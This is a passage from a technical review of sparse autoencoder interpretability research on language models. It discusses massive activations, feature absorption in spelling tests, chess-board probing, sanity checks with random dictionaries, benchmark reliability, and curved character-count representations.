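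The figure of 47 in 50 also depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's value with another of its own nonzero values instead of zero, 83 percent of GPT-2's top 50 recurred, and 52 percent of Qwen's. In a separate set of runs, ignoring the first token when measuring the loss raised GPT-2's figure from 5.5 to 70 percent. Researchers commonly rank latents by setting them to zero, and this choice has practical consequences. In one test, Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's verb between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. This never worked in GPT-2, Qwen or Pythia-1.4B, another small open model. When they excluded latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking, it worked 9, 4 and 32 percent of the time, respectively.

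Massive activations account for only a small part of the instability between runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, found that two dictionaries for Llama-3-8B shared only about 30 percent of their latents. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries, which are for other models, shared 47 to 66 percent, and removing PC1 from the training data left that share about the same on average.

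The instability is less serious if the unmatched latents in each dictionary span the same subspace, meaning the set of all vectors that can be built by combining them. For example, any two arrows on a sheet of paper that aren't parallel can be combined to reach every point on it, so many different pairs span the same plane. According to Delisle and Tan, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that this is often true of unstable latents. The subspaces they span largely recur, even though the individual latents don't. A probe that combines latents could then find the same information in either dictionary, while a person who describes them one by one would write two different accounts of the same network.

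The latents aligned with PC1 only partly fit this picture. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces they spanned in different runs on Qwen had a similarity of 0.36, compared with 0.04 for random subspaces of the same size. In GPT-2, the similarity was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for random subspaces.

### Bypassing PC1

To fix this, Delisle and Tan propose subtracting PC1 from each activation, training the dictionary on what remains, and adding PC1 back to the reconstruction unchanged. This bypass is a simpler version of the side channel that Deng and colleagues gave their dictionaries, with one fixed direction instead of 24 learned ones.

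| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU with bypass | Top 50 shared, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 6% → 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 5.5% → 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 39.5% → 94.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 92% → 94.5% |

In Qwen, the bypass cuts the content FVU by a third and the rise in loss from substituting the reconstruction by 44 percent, to 0.065 nats. The bypass adds one number per token, but almost all of the improvement in content FVU remains if the dictionary gives up one latent to compensate. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the standard dictionaries for both Qwen and GPT-2 have directions at least slightly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, the count is 27 for Qwen and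 only 3 for GPT-2, which probably explains why Qwen benefits so much more from the bypass.

In the other models that Delisle and Tan tested, the content FVU fell by only 1 to 5 percent of its value. The two Gemma models hardly changed, since their top latents were already reproducible. Probes on 20 latents did about equally well with and without the bypass. With the bypass, written descriptions of the top latents better predicted when the latents were active in GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models, but did worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. Even in Qwen, the dictionary still misses more than a fifth of the content. The bypass clearly helps where one direction dominates, but for most models its main benefit is a more accurate score and a more reliable ranking.

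### Little variance, large effect

Removing PC1 corrects the FVU for one direction that has far more variance than content. The content FVU still underweights some other directions that matter much more than their variance suggests.

Anthropic researchers found an example in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make the model likely to say a particular word, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they computed the average effect of a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ on the stream at the end of the model:

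$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's last step gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. The J-space (named after the Jacobian, the mathematical term for $J_\ell$) consists of all vectors that can be built from a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the activations' variance.

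The researchers then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Just before the model answered, they could read "Soccer" from the J-space. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

To test whether the J-space matters more than other directions, the researchers also took a vector for each concept from the model's activations when it was asked about that concept, and split the vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping concepts along it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping along the remainder, which held about 93 percent of the variance, did so in 5 percent. That effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates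 fixed, so it must have passed through the J-space in later layers.

These percentages need some care because the researchers scaled both parts to the same length, which made the J-space part nearly four times as long relative to the remainder as it naturally is. The experiment therefore measures how sensitive the answer is to each direction, not how much each part contributes at its usual size. Unsurprisingly, directions chosen for their effect on words do affect words, though the gap is strikingly large.

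The other 93 percent also contributes to the model's behaviour. When the J-space is suppressed, the model still produces fluent text and understands its input, though it has trouble with more complex reasoning. Pranav Viswanath describes a similar experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in a forum note. The model did not report concepts injected outside the J-space, but they still influenced its behaviour. A dictionary with an FVU of a few percent could therefore lose nearly everything the model can report.

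### Much variance, little effect

The opposite mismatch wastes latents. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) compares ordinary, or "local", dictionaries for GPT-2 small with dictionaries trained end to end. End-to-end training inserts the reconstruction into the model and minimises the KL divergence between the resulting and original predictions, plus the usual sparsity penalty. A variant also penalises errors in the activations of later layers, so that the model reaches its predictions in roughly the original way.

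At layer 6, a local dictionary needed 69 active latents per token to limit the rise in loss to about 0.14 nats. The purely end-to-end dictionary needed only 28 for the same rise, and the variant had a slightly smaller rise with 37. The local dictionary must therefore have used many latents for things that matter little to the predictions.

At layer 10, Braun and colleagues mapped the latents' directions and found a region with 593 latents from the local dictionary and only 2 from the variant. The texts that activated the 593 had no common theme, but these latents all pointed partly away from PC1, which in GPT-2 is almost exactly the direction of the first token's massive activation. The local dictionary reproduced this direction accurately at every position, but the variant did so only on the first token. The variant's correlation with the original value was 0.996 there and 0.26 on later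 tokens.

The neglect did little harm. When Braun and colleagues replaced the PC1 value on later tokens with one from another text, the KL divergence was 0.01, the lowest among the 30 directions with the most variance. Some of the 593 latents are interpretable on their own, so they may not all be wasted.

Delisle and Tan ran a test that reconciles this with the finding that models break down without PC1. Replacing GPT-2's PC1 value with its overall average raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.73 nats, while replacing it with the average for the same position in the text left the loss at 3.93. GPT-2 depends on a huge value on the first token and barely uses the variation elsewhere. Qwen's loss, however, rose from 2.6 to 4.4 nats even with the average for each position. A direction can therefore be essential on one token and have almost no effect on the next, which a single share of variance can't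 show.

Training on predictions also has drawbacks. Two purely end-to-end dictionaries from different runs had very different latents, although both preserved the predictions. Their reconstructions also led to quite different activations in later layers, so the model may have reached the same predictions through different computations. Local dictionaries and the variant were much more consistent between runs. The local ones used ReLU, which Delisle and Tan also found far more reproducible than TopK.

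## Spelling and chess: features missed by dictionaries that reconstruct well

Even a dictionary with no reconstruction error can misrepresent a network's features. One of its latents may appear to detect a property but stay inactive on many tokens that have it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this failure absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

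### Zero error and a silent latent

Take two features with directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The second is present only when the first is, just as a token can be the word "short" only if it starts with S. Each has strength 1 when present, so an activation can be $0$, $f_1$ or $f_1 + f_2$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of dictionaries with two latents, in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

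$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot x\big), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(f_2 \cdot x), \qquad \hat{x} = z_1 f_1 + z_2\,(f_2 + \delta f_1).$$

| Activation | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0 | 0 | $0$ |
| $f_1$ | 1 | 0 | $f_1$ |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | $1-\delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. At $\delta = 0$, each latent tracks one feature. At $\delta = 1$, the first latent does not activate when the second feature is present, and the second latent supplies both directions.

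The sparsity penalty does depend on $\delta$. If the first feature occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and together with the second with probability $p_{11}$, the average sum of the latents is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta),$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. With $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Since the error is always zero, training has a reason to silence the first latent and none to keep it active.

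Some of this reduction comes from making the second latent's direction longer. The penalty that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet increases with that length, but absorption still lowers the penalty, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ at $\delta = 1$ for a token with both features. A TopK dictionary has no penalty, but full absorption lets it represent this token with one active latent instead of two and use the other for something else.

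The information about the first feature is scattered, in the sense used earlier, but still present, because the feature's strength is always $z_1 + \delta z_2$. Adding two latents is easy, but recovering "starts with S" could require adding thousands, because thousands of words start with S and each may have its own latent that absorbs the letter.

The guarantee that Peng and colleagues proved doesn't cover this case. It requires that, for any two atomic features, each sometimes appears without the other, and here the second never appears without the first.

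The algebra compares dictionaries within one family and doesn't show that training reaches $\delta = 1$. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained a dictionary with four latents on artificial activations built from four features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, absorption appeared as predicted, and the dictionary still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

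Absorption was partial when the data was less tidy. When the first feature's strength varied a little, its latent still activated alongside the second feature, but at about 0.2 instead of 1, and it did not activate when the first feature was weaker than usual. Some absorption remained even when, 5 percent of the time, the second feature occurred without the first.

### The word "short"

Identifying a word's first letter is a convenient test on a real model because anyone can check the right answer for every token. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word. For each probe, they then looked for the best-matching latent in each Gemma Scope dictionary.

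They scored the latents by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's active tokens that have the property) and recall (the share of tokens with the property on which it is active):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent detected words that start with S (F1 of 0.81). It activated on most of these words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

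This second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent was on other words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

To test whether the model relied on this, the researchers set one latent at a time to zero. They added the error vector back to the reconstruction, so nothing else in the activation changed. According to Shi and colleagues, removing the "short" latent lowered the score of the letter S by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. A drop of 6 cuts the odds of S against a typical other letter by a factor of about 400. After the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" latent, deleting the rest of it had no significant effect.

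This is strong evidence of absorption for one word in one dictionary. To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly even though every main latent for the letter was inactive. They counted a token as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The share of correctly classified tokens that met these criteria averaged as high as about 35% in some dictionaries. It was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents.

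The rate depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and they did not estimate how often it counts false cases. They think it is probably too low, because it ignores partial absorption and cases in which several latents absorb a feature together. It also can't detect absorption after layer 17, where attention has already moved information about the letter to a later token and deleting a latent at the word itself has little effect. The rate could be quite different for properties other than spelling.

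Common checks of a latent would miss this problem. The texts that activate the main latent most strongly all fit the description "starts with S", and in the two-feature example the latent's direction remains exactly $f_1$ even when the latent is inactive. Only a test of recall, on tokens chosen because they have the property, shows that the latent fails to activate on some of them. This matters to anyone who wants to use a latent to detect something, such as harmful requests.

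### Splitting, hedging and the number of active latents

Splitting occurs when a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones, and absorption is a harmful form of it. In a layer-0 dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Little is lost in this split, because the two latents together cover the letter and are both easy to identify. In absorption, the general latent seems to cover every token starting with the letter but misses some, and examining that latent doesn't reveal the exceptions.

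Splitting doesn't prove that the network makes the finer distinction. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data made of two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary with two latents, over a wide range of penalties. The extra latents can fit some of the random spread within each cluster, so splitting can lower the loss even when the data has only two real groups.

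A dictionary that is too narrow makes the opposite mistake, which researchers call hedging. It mixes features that tend to occur together into one latent. Take the two features above and suppose that the first occurs alone on 20 percent of tokens and both occur on 10 percent. The average squared length of the activations is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.4$. With the offsets set to zero, three small dictionaries compare as follows:

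| Dictionary | Directions | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|
| One latent, correct direction | $f_1$ | 25% |
| One latent, best reconstruction | $0.92\,f_1 + 0.38\,f_2$ | 15% |
| Two latents, one active per token, correct directions | $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 25% |
| Two latents, one active per token, absorbing | $f_1$ and $0.71\,f_1 + 0.71\,f_2$ | 0% |

With only one latent, tilting it toward the second feature lowers the reconstruction error, so the tilt occurs even without a sparsity penalty. The latent then matches neither feature exactly.

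In the last two rows, the dictionary has enough latents for both features, but L0 is too low for it to use both on a token that contains both features. The correct dictionary loses a quarter of the squared length, while the absorbing one loses nothing. Researchers often compare dictionaries by their reconstruction error at the same L0, which would favor the wrong dictionary here.

An L0 that is too high also causes mixtures, because training can combine several imprecise latents whose errors cancel. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, found both problems and concluded that many commonly used dictionaries have too few active latents. In the spelling tests, latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and the reverse in those with a high L0. The cleanest latents for first letters came from dictionaries with an L0 of about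 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but none matched the probes.

Changing L0 therefore changes what the latents represent as well as how much detail they keep. The right value is hard to find in a real model because nobody knows how many features are present on a typical token.

### Reading a chessboard from the latents

Board games have many properties whose correct values are known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that such models represent the state of the board. The chess model makes a legal move 99.8 percent of the time.

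Twelve kinds of chess piece on 64 squares give 768 possible properties, such as a white knight on f3. The researchers trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game on activations after the sixth of eight layers and scored them in two ways.

Coverage measures whether each property has its own latent. It is the average, over all properties, of the highest F1 that any single latent achieves for that property. Board reconstruction allows several latents to represent the same property. In 1,000 games, the researchers identified every latent that indicated some property with a precision of at least 0.95. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that a piece was on a square whenever any of the latents for that property was active, and calculated the F1 of the resulting board.

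| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best dictionary | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Dictionary for an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Information scattered across several latents would produce this combination of low coverage and much higher reconstruction. Suppose four latents detect a knight on f3 without false alarms, but each fires in a different quarter of the positions where the knight is there. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. Coverage for this property is therefore 0.4, even though the four latents together reconstruct it perfectly.

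The remaining gap in chess, between 0.85 and 0.98, is harder to interpret. The missing information could be in the error vector or in latents that are not precise enough for the 0.95 rule. Karvonen and colleagues warn that reading the board from the latents in another way could give quite different results.

High scores can also mislead. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary for the chess model's first layer scored 0.52 on board reconstruction, although probes found little information about the board in that layer. When the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. Early in a game, many pieces haven't moved, so a latent can predict their positions correctly without representing the board.

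The usual scores, L0 and loss recovered, did not capture some differences between the dictionaries. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents did no better on these scores than those with 4,096, but had higher coverage and board reconstruction. Greater width improved these two measures but made absorption worse in the spelling test, so neither result shows that wide dictionaries are better or worse in general.

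### Three matches out of 3,200

In synthetic data, researchers choose the true features themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built each activation from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. It gave the dictionaries the advantage of matching the data in size and sparsity, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

BatchTopK, one of the designs, keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. It explained 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

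A dictionary can explain so much with the wrong directions because it contains many directions to choose from. In a 100-dimensional space, 20 independent directions chosen at random would capture about 20 percent of an activation's squared length on average, because they span a fifth of the dimensions. Choosing a good set of 20 from 3,200 for each activation captures far more.

The task was possible, since an ordinary TopK dictionary recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. TopK's advantage shrank when some features were much more common than others, as they are in language. It then recovered 43 percent of the directions, while the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, though all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. Almost all the features the dictionaries found were among the most common, much as the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary found the London boroughs that are mentioned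 more often.

Even these counts may be too generous, because a latent can have the right direction and still fail to respond to the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a toy model that represented 22 features well. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 matching latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one. One cause is that the usual matching rule ignores the sign of the cosine. If a network stores two features in exactly opposite directions, a single latent matches both perfectly but is active for only one.

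### Dictionaries with random directions

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers need another way to tell whether a score reflects what a dictionary has learned. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on the same activations but deliberately limited what they could learn. One had its encoder fixed at random starting values, and another had its decoder directions fixed at random. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

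The scores mentioned earlier, 0.87 for handicapped dictionaries and 0.90 for fully trained ones, come from a test called automated interpretability. For each latent, the language model GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 texts on which the latent was most active and wrote a description of it. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activated the latent, as half of them did. Random guessing would score 0.5.

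Other tests gave the following results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well one or five latents can classify texts by properties such as topic or language, where guessing again scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
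|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. The probing results support this conclusion well, since a single latent with a random direction scores almost as well as a trained one. With about 74,000 latents to choose from, some will correlate with a given topic by chance.

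The editing results are less damaging than they seem, because the dictionary that matches the score of full training is the soft-frozen one, whose directions are far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value consists of 0.8 times that value plus 0.6 times some direction at right angles to it. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature is nearly at right angles to a random starting direction, so training can still give a latent a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for a cosine of only about 0.3 with the feature, lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. With fully frozen directions, the score was 0.55, clearly below that of the trained dictionary.

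For BatchTopK, the near tie on automated interpretability also involves soft-frozen directions, which scored 0.88. But truly random directions can look meaningful too. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed people the sentences that most activated various directions in BERT, an early Google language model. People found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for individual coordinates and 82 percent of the sets for random directions, but in only 14 percent of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Similar texts have similar activations, so the texts that most activate almost any direction tend to have something in common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

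Trained dictionaries do much better than dictionaries with random frozen directions on a more demanding test of control. Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". They took an activation from a sentence that differed, for example in its names, and tested whether editing a few latents could have the same effect as inserting that whole activation. A few latents with unsuitable directions can't reproduce a specific change, however many latents there are to choose from. The test doesn't prove that the edited latents are the network's own features, since different sets of latents might produce the same change.

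### How reliable are the benchmarks?

SAEBench, a public benchmark by Karvonen and other researchers, combines several such tests. According to Shi and colleagues, it compares more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on eight measures. Different dictionaries do best on different measures. Widening dictionaries from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability in every design, but made absorption worse in all but one.

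The exception was the Matryoshka dictionary. Its training requires the first part of the list of latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then a longer part, and so on up to the whole list. A general latent for S in the first part can't stay inactive on "short" while a specific latent further down activates instead, because the first part would then reconstruct "short" badly. In one comparison on Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, while the variance explained fell by only two percentage points. On the board-game models, Matryoshka dictionaries did no better than other designs.

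Some of the benchmark's scores are also very noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) repeated each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary. The probing and causal-editing scores varied by 0.3 percent or less. Targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether deleting latents for one concept affects only that concept, varied by 16 to 39 percent when few latents were deleted, so a single run of that test is weak evidence that one dictionary is better than another.

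Repeating a test can't show whether it rewards the right thing. To check this in their audit, Shi and colleagues used synthetic data with 16,384 known features and built an ideal dictionary, which contained 4,096 of the true directions and always gave them their exact values. They report that on another SAEBench measure, spurious correlation removal, this dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones. They advise against using either measure.

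Probing is repeatable, but on the synthetic data it barely distinguished good dictionaries from mediocre ones. Its accuracy was above 0.99 for dictionaries whose average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The audit found that reconstruction error was the most stable measure and the best at separating dictionaries, but this error can be zero even when absorption occurs.

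### When the model itself merges features

Calling a merged latent a mistake assumes that the network keeps the features apart. If two properties almost always occur together, a network might store them as one. A latent that merges them would then describe the network correctly, and the researcher's list of features would be wrong. Shi and colleagues raise this objection to studies of hedging, and point out that reconstruction alone can't show whether the network keeps the features apart.

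The objection doesn't apply to the synthetic data, where the researchers generated each activation from separate features. It partly applies to chess, mostly for strategic concepts such as pins. Even the linear probes had an F1 below 0.95 on 6 of the 15 strategic concepts tested, and the dictionaries did worst on the same concepts. The model may not represent these concepts in the way the researchers defined them. But probes can recover the positions of individual pieces almost perfectly, and earlier work on Othello models had shown that linear representations of the board can be edited. Merging by the model therefore probably doesn't explain the low coverage of board positions.

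The spelling case is less clear. The ablation shows that later layers depend on the S direction in the activation for "short", which suggests that they read the letter there as they do for other words. But an early layer may well process "short" as a whole and write its meaning and first letter into the residual stream as a single vector. One latent would then faithfully describe what that layer writes, even though explaining how the model spells the word requires a separate latent for the letter.

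## Counting characters: a curved representation cut into separate features

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a language model trained on them has to predict where each line will end. To do this, it must work out how many characters the current line contains, although it receives tokens without their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, represents this number as a position along a curve. The paper's dictionary represents the same curve with ten separate latents.

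### Days and months on a circle

The simplest such curve is a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles in the open-weight models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped each dictionary's latents by the similarity of their directions, reconstructed activations with one group at a time, and looked for shapes in the results. One group's reconstructions placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and another's did the same with the months.

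They treat a circle as one feature because it can't be divided into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. On a circle of radius 1, if one coordinate is 1, the other must be 0. By contrast, the latitude and longitude of a place could count as two features.

To test whether models use these circles, the researchers asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions correctly. In its early layers, changing only the position on the circle shifted the scores of the possible answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation for the day. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

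The positions between the days may not mean anything either. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an early activation of Llama-3.1-8B gradually around the circle. Later activations changed little near each day and quickly in between, as expected from seven separate states. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. This is good evidence against a continuous scale of time on the circle, but days are separate to begin with, and a quantity such as temperature may behave differently.

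### Approximating a circle with separate directions

If activations occur at only seven points on a circle, seven latents can reconstruct them exactly with one active at a time. A continuous circle is harder. Suppose that its radius is 1, that every position is equally likely, and that a dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced directions but may use only one per token. The nearest direction is at an angle $\varphi$ of at most $\pi/n$ from the activation. The best value for its latent is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves an error of length $\sin\varphi$. The mean squared error is therefore

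$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\varphi\;d\varphi \;\approx\; \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}.$$

This error is 0.05 for 8 directions and 0.003 for 32. The variance of the circle is 1, so these numbers are also the FVU. Using four times as many directions divides the error by about 16, and adding more can make it as small as desired.

With two latents active at once, four directions, pointing east, north, west and south, are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. For example, the point 30 degrees north of east is 0.87 times the east direction plus 0.5 times the north direction. Curvature therefore need not leave a permanent error, so low-dimensional curves alone are a poor explanation for the constant in the scaling fits.

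A dictionary may still learn more than four directions, because a ReLU dictionary's penalty depends on the sum of the latents:

| Directions | Mean squared error, one active | Mean sum of latents, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 0.003 | 1.003 |

With two active latents, all three dictionaries reconstruct the circle perfectly, but the wider ones have a lower penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved a general version of this in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. If the penalty is small enough and the latents always take their best values, adding a direction lowers the training loss even when the existing directions can reconstruct the feature exactly.

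They also extended the error calculation to features that fill $d$ dimensions. With $k$ active latents, where $k$ is less than $d$, keeping the error's length below $\varepsilon$ takes a number of directions that grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}.$$

The exponent is 1 for a circle with one active latent, which agrees with the formula above. For a sphere in six dimensions it is 5, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 32.

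All these dictionaries lose the fact that the latents belong to one object. A list of eight latents doesn't show that number 5 lies between numbers 2 and 7, or that the eight are related at all. Their directions provide a clue, since neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71. But with only four directions, neighbours are at right angles, as unrelated latents might be.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides on a line break

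Gurnee and colleagues broke ordinary prose into lines with maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. In one example with a width of 50, the current line has 42 characters and the next word should be "aluminum". With the space before it, the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model predicts a line break. If the next word is "tin", the model writes it on the same line.

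The researchers averaged the early residual stream at each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95 percent of their variance. A linear probe could still predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, because it measures position along only one direction and the curve can bend in the others without affecting the prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the part of the activation in these six dimensions with the average for another count, and this changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing those dimensions raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar experiment on another model, in which removing the count's subspace raised the average line-breaking error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150. The curve in that model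 had no simple formula, since an idealised helix explained only 18 percent of its variance over the full range of counts.

A curve is a compromise between giving each count its own perpendicular direction, which would take 150 dimensions, and using a straight line, which would have to be very long to keep 150 positions far enough apart. A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. The model stores the width of each earlier line on the token that ended it, along a similar curve. An attention head takes the inner product of a vector from the current token and one from each earlier token. If the count and the width lay on straight lines, the inner product would just multiply them, and the result would grow with either one.

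On a circle, the head can detect that a line is nearly full. Put the count $c$ at the angle $\theta_c$ and the width $w$ at the angle $\theta_w$, and let the head rotate the count by a small angle $\delta$. The inner product is then

$$\cos(\theta_c + \delta - \theta_w),$$

which is largest when the width is slightly ahead of the count. The same rotation works for every width. The curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku are more complicated than circles, but some of its attention heads do something very similar. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's transformation, each count is almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width.

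One head produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, but several heads with different offsets together distinguish these cases. Later in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranks a random line break above a random other token 91 percent of the time. Some of its errors come from the model's wrong guesses about the next word.

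The researchers used this account to disrupt the model. They had noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

### The same curve as ten latents

The dictionary in this study has 10 million latents and covers several layers at once. Ten of the latents track the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so two are active for most counts. The ranges get wider as the count rises. A reconstruction from these ten latents follows the curve closely, with mild kinks near the latents' directions. Very little information about the count is therefore lost, but it is spread over ten latents in an orderly way.

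Cutting the curve into separate latents makes the explanation longer. To describe a head's rotation in terms of latents, we have to list how strongly each latent for the count matches each latent for the width. With ten of each, that would take 100 numbers, while a rotation of a circle takes one angle. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax". They could reduce it here because they knew which quantity to measure, but many concepts have no obvious scale.

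They also needed the latents to find the curve. Their first attempt, with probes alone, made little progress because they didn't know that the model represents the count and the width separately, or that it stores the width only on line breaks. The latents were still hard to interpret because dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their differences became clear only on artificial texts with known line lengths. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares position latents in open models with their automated descriptions and also finds failures.

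### Five designs, no compact group

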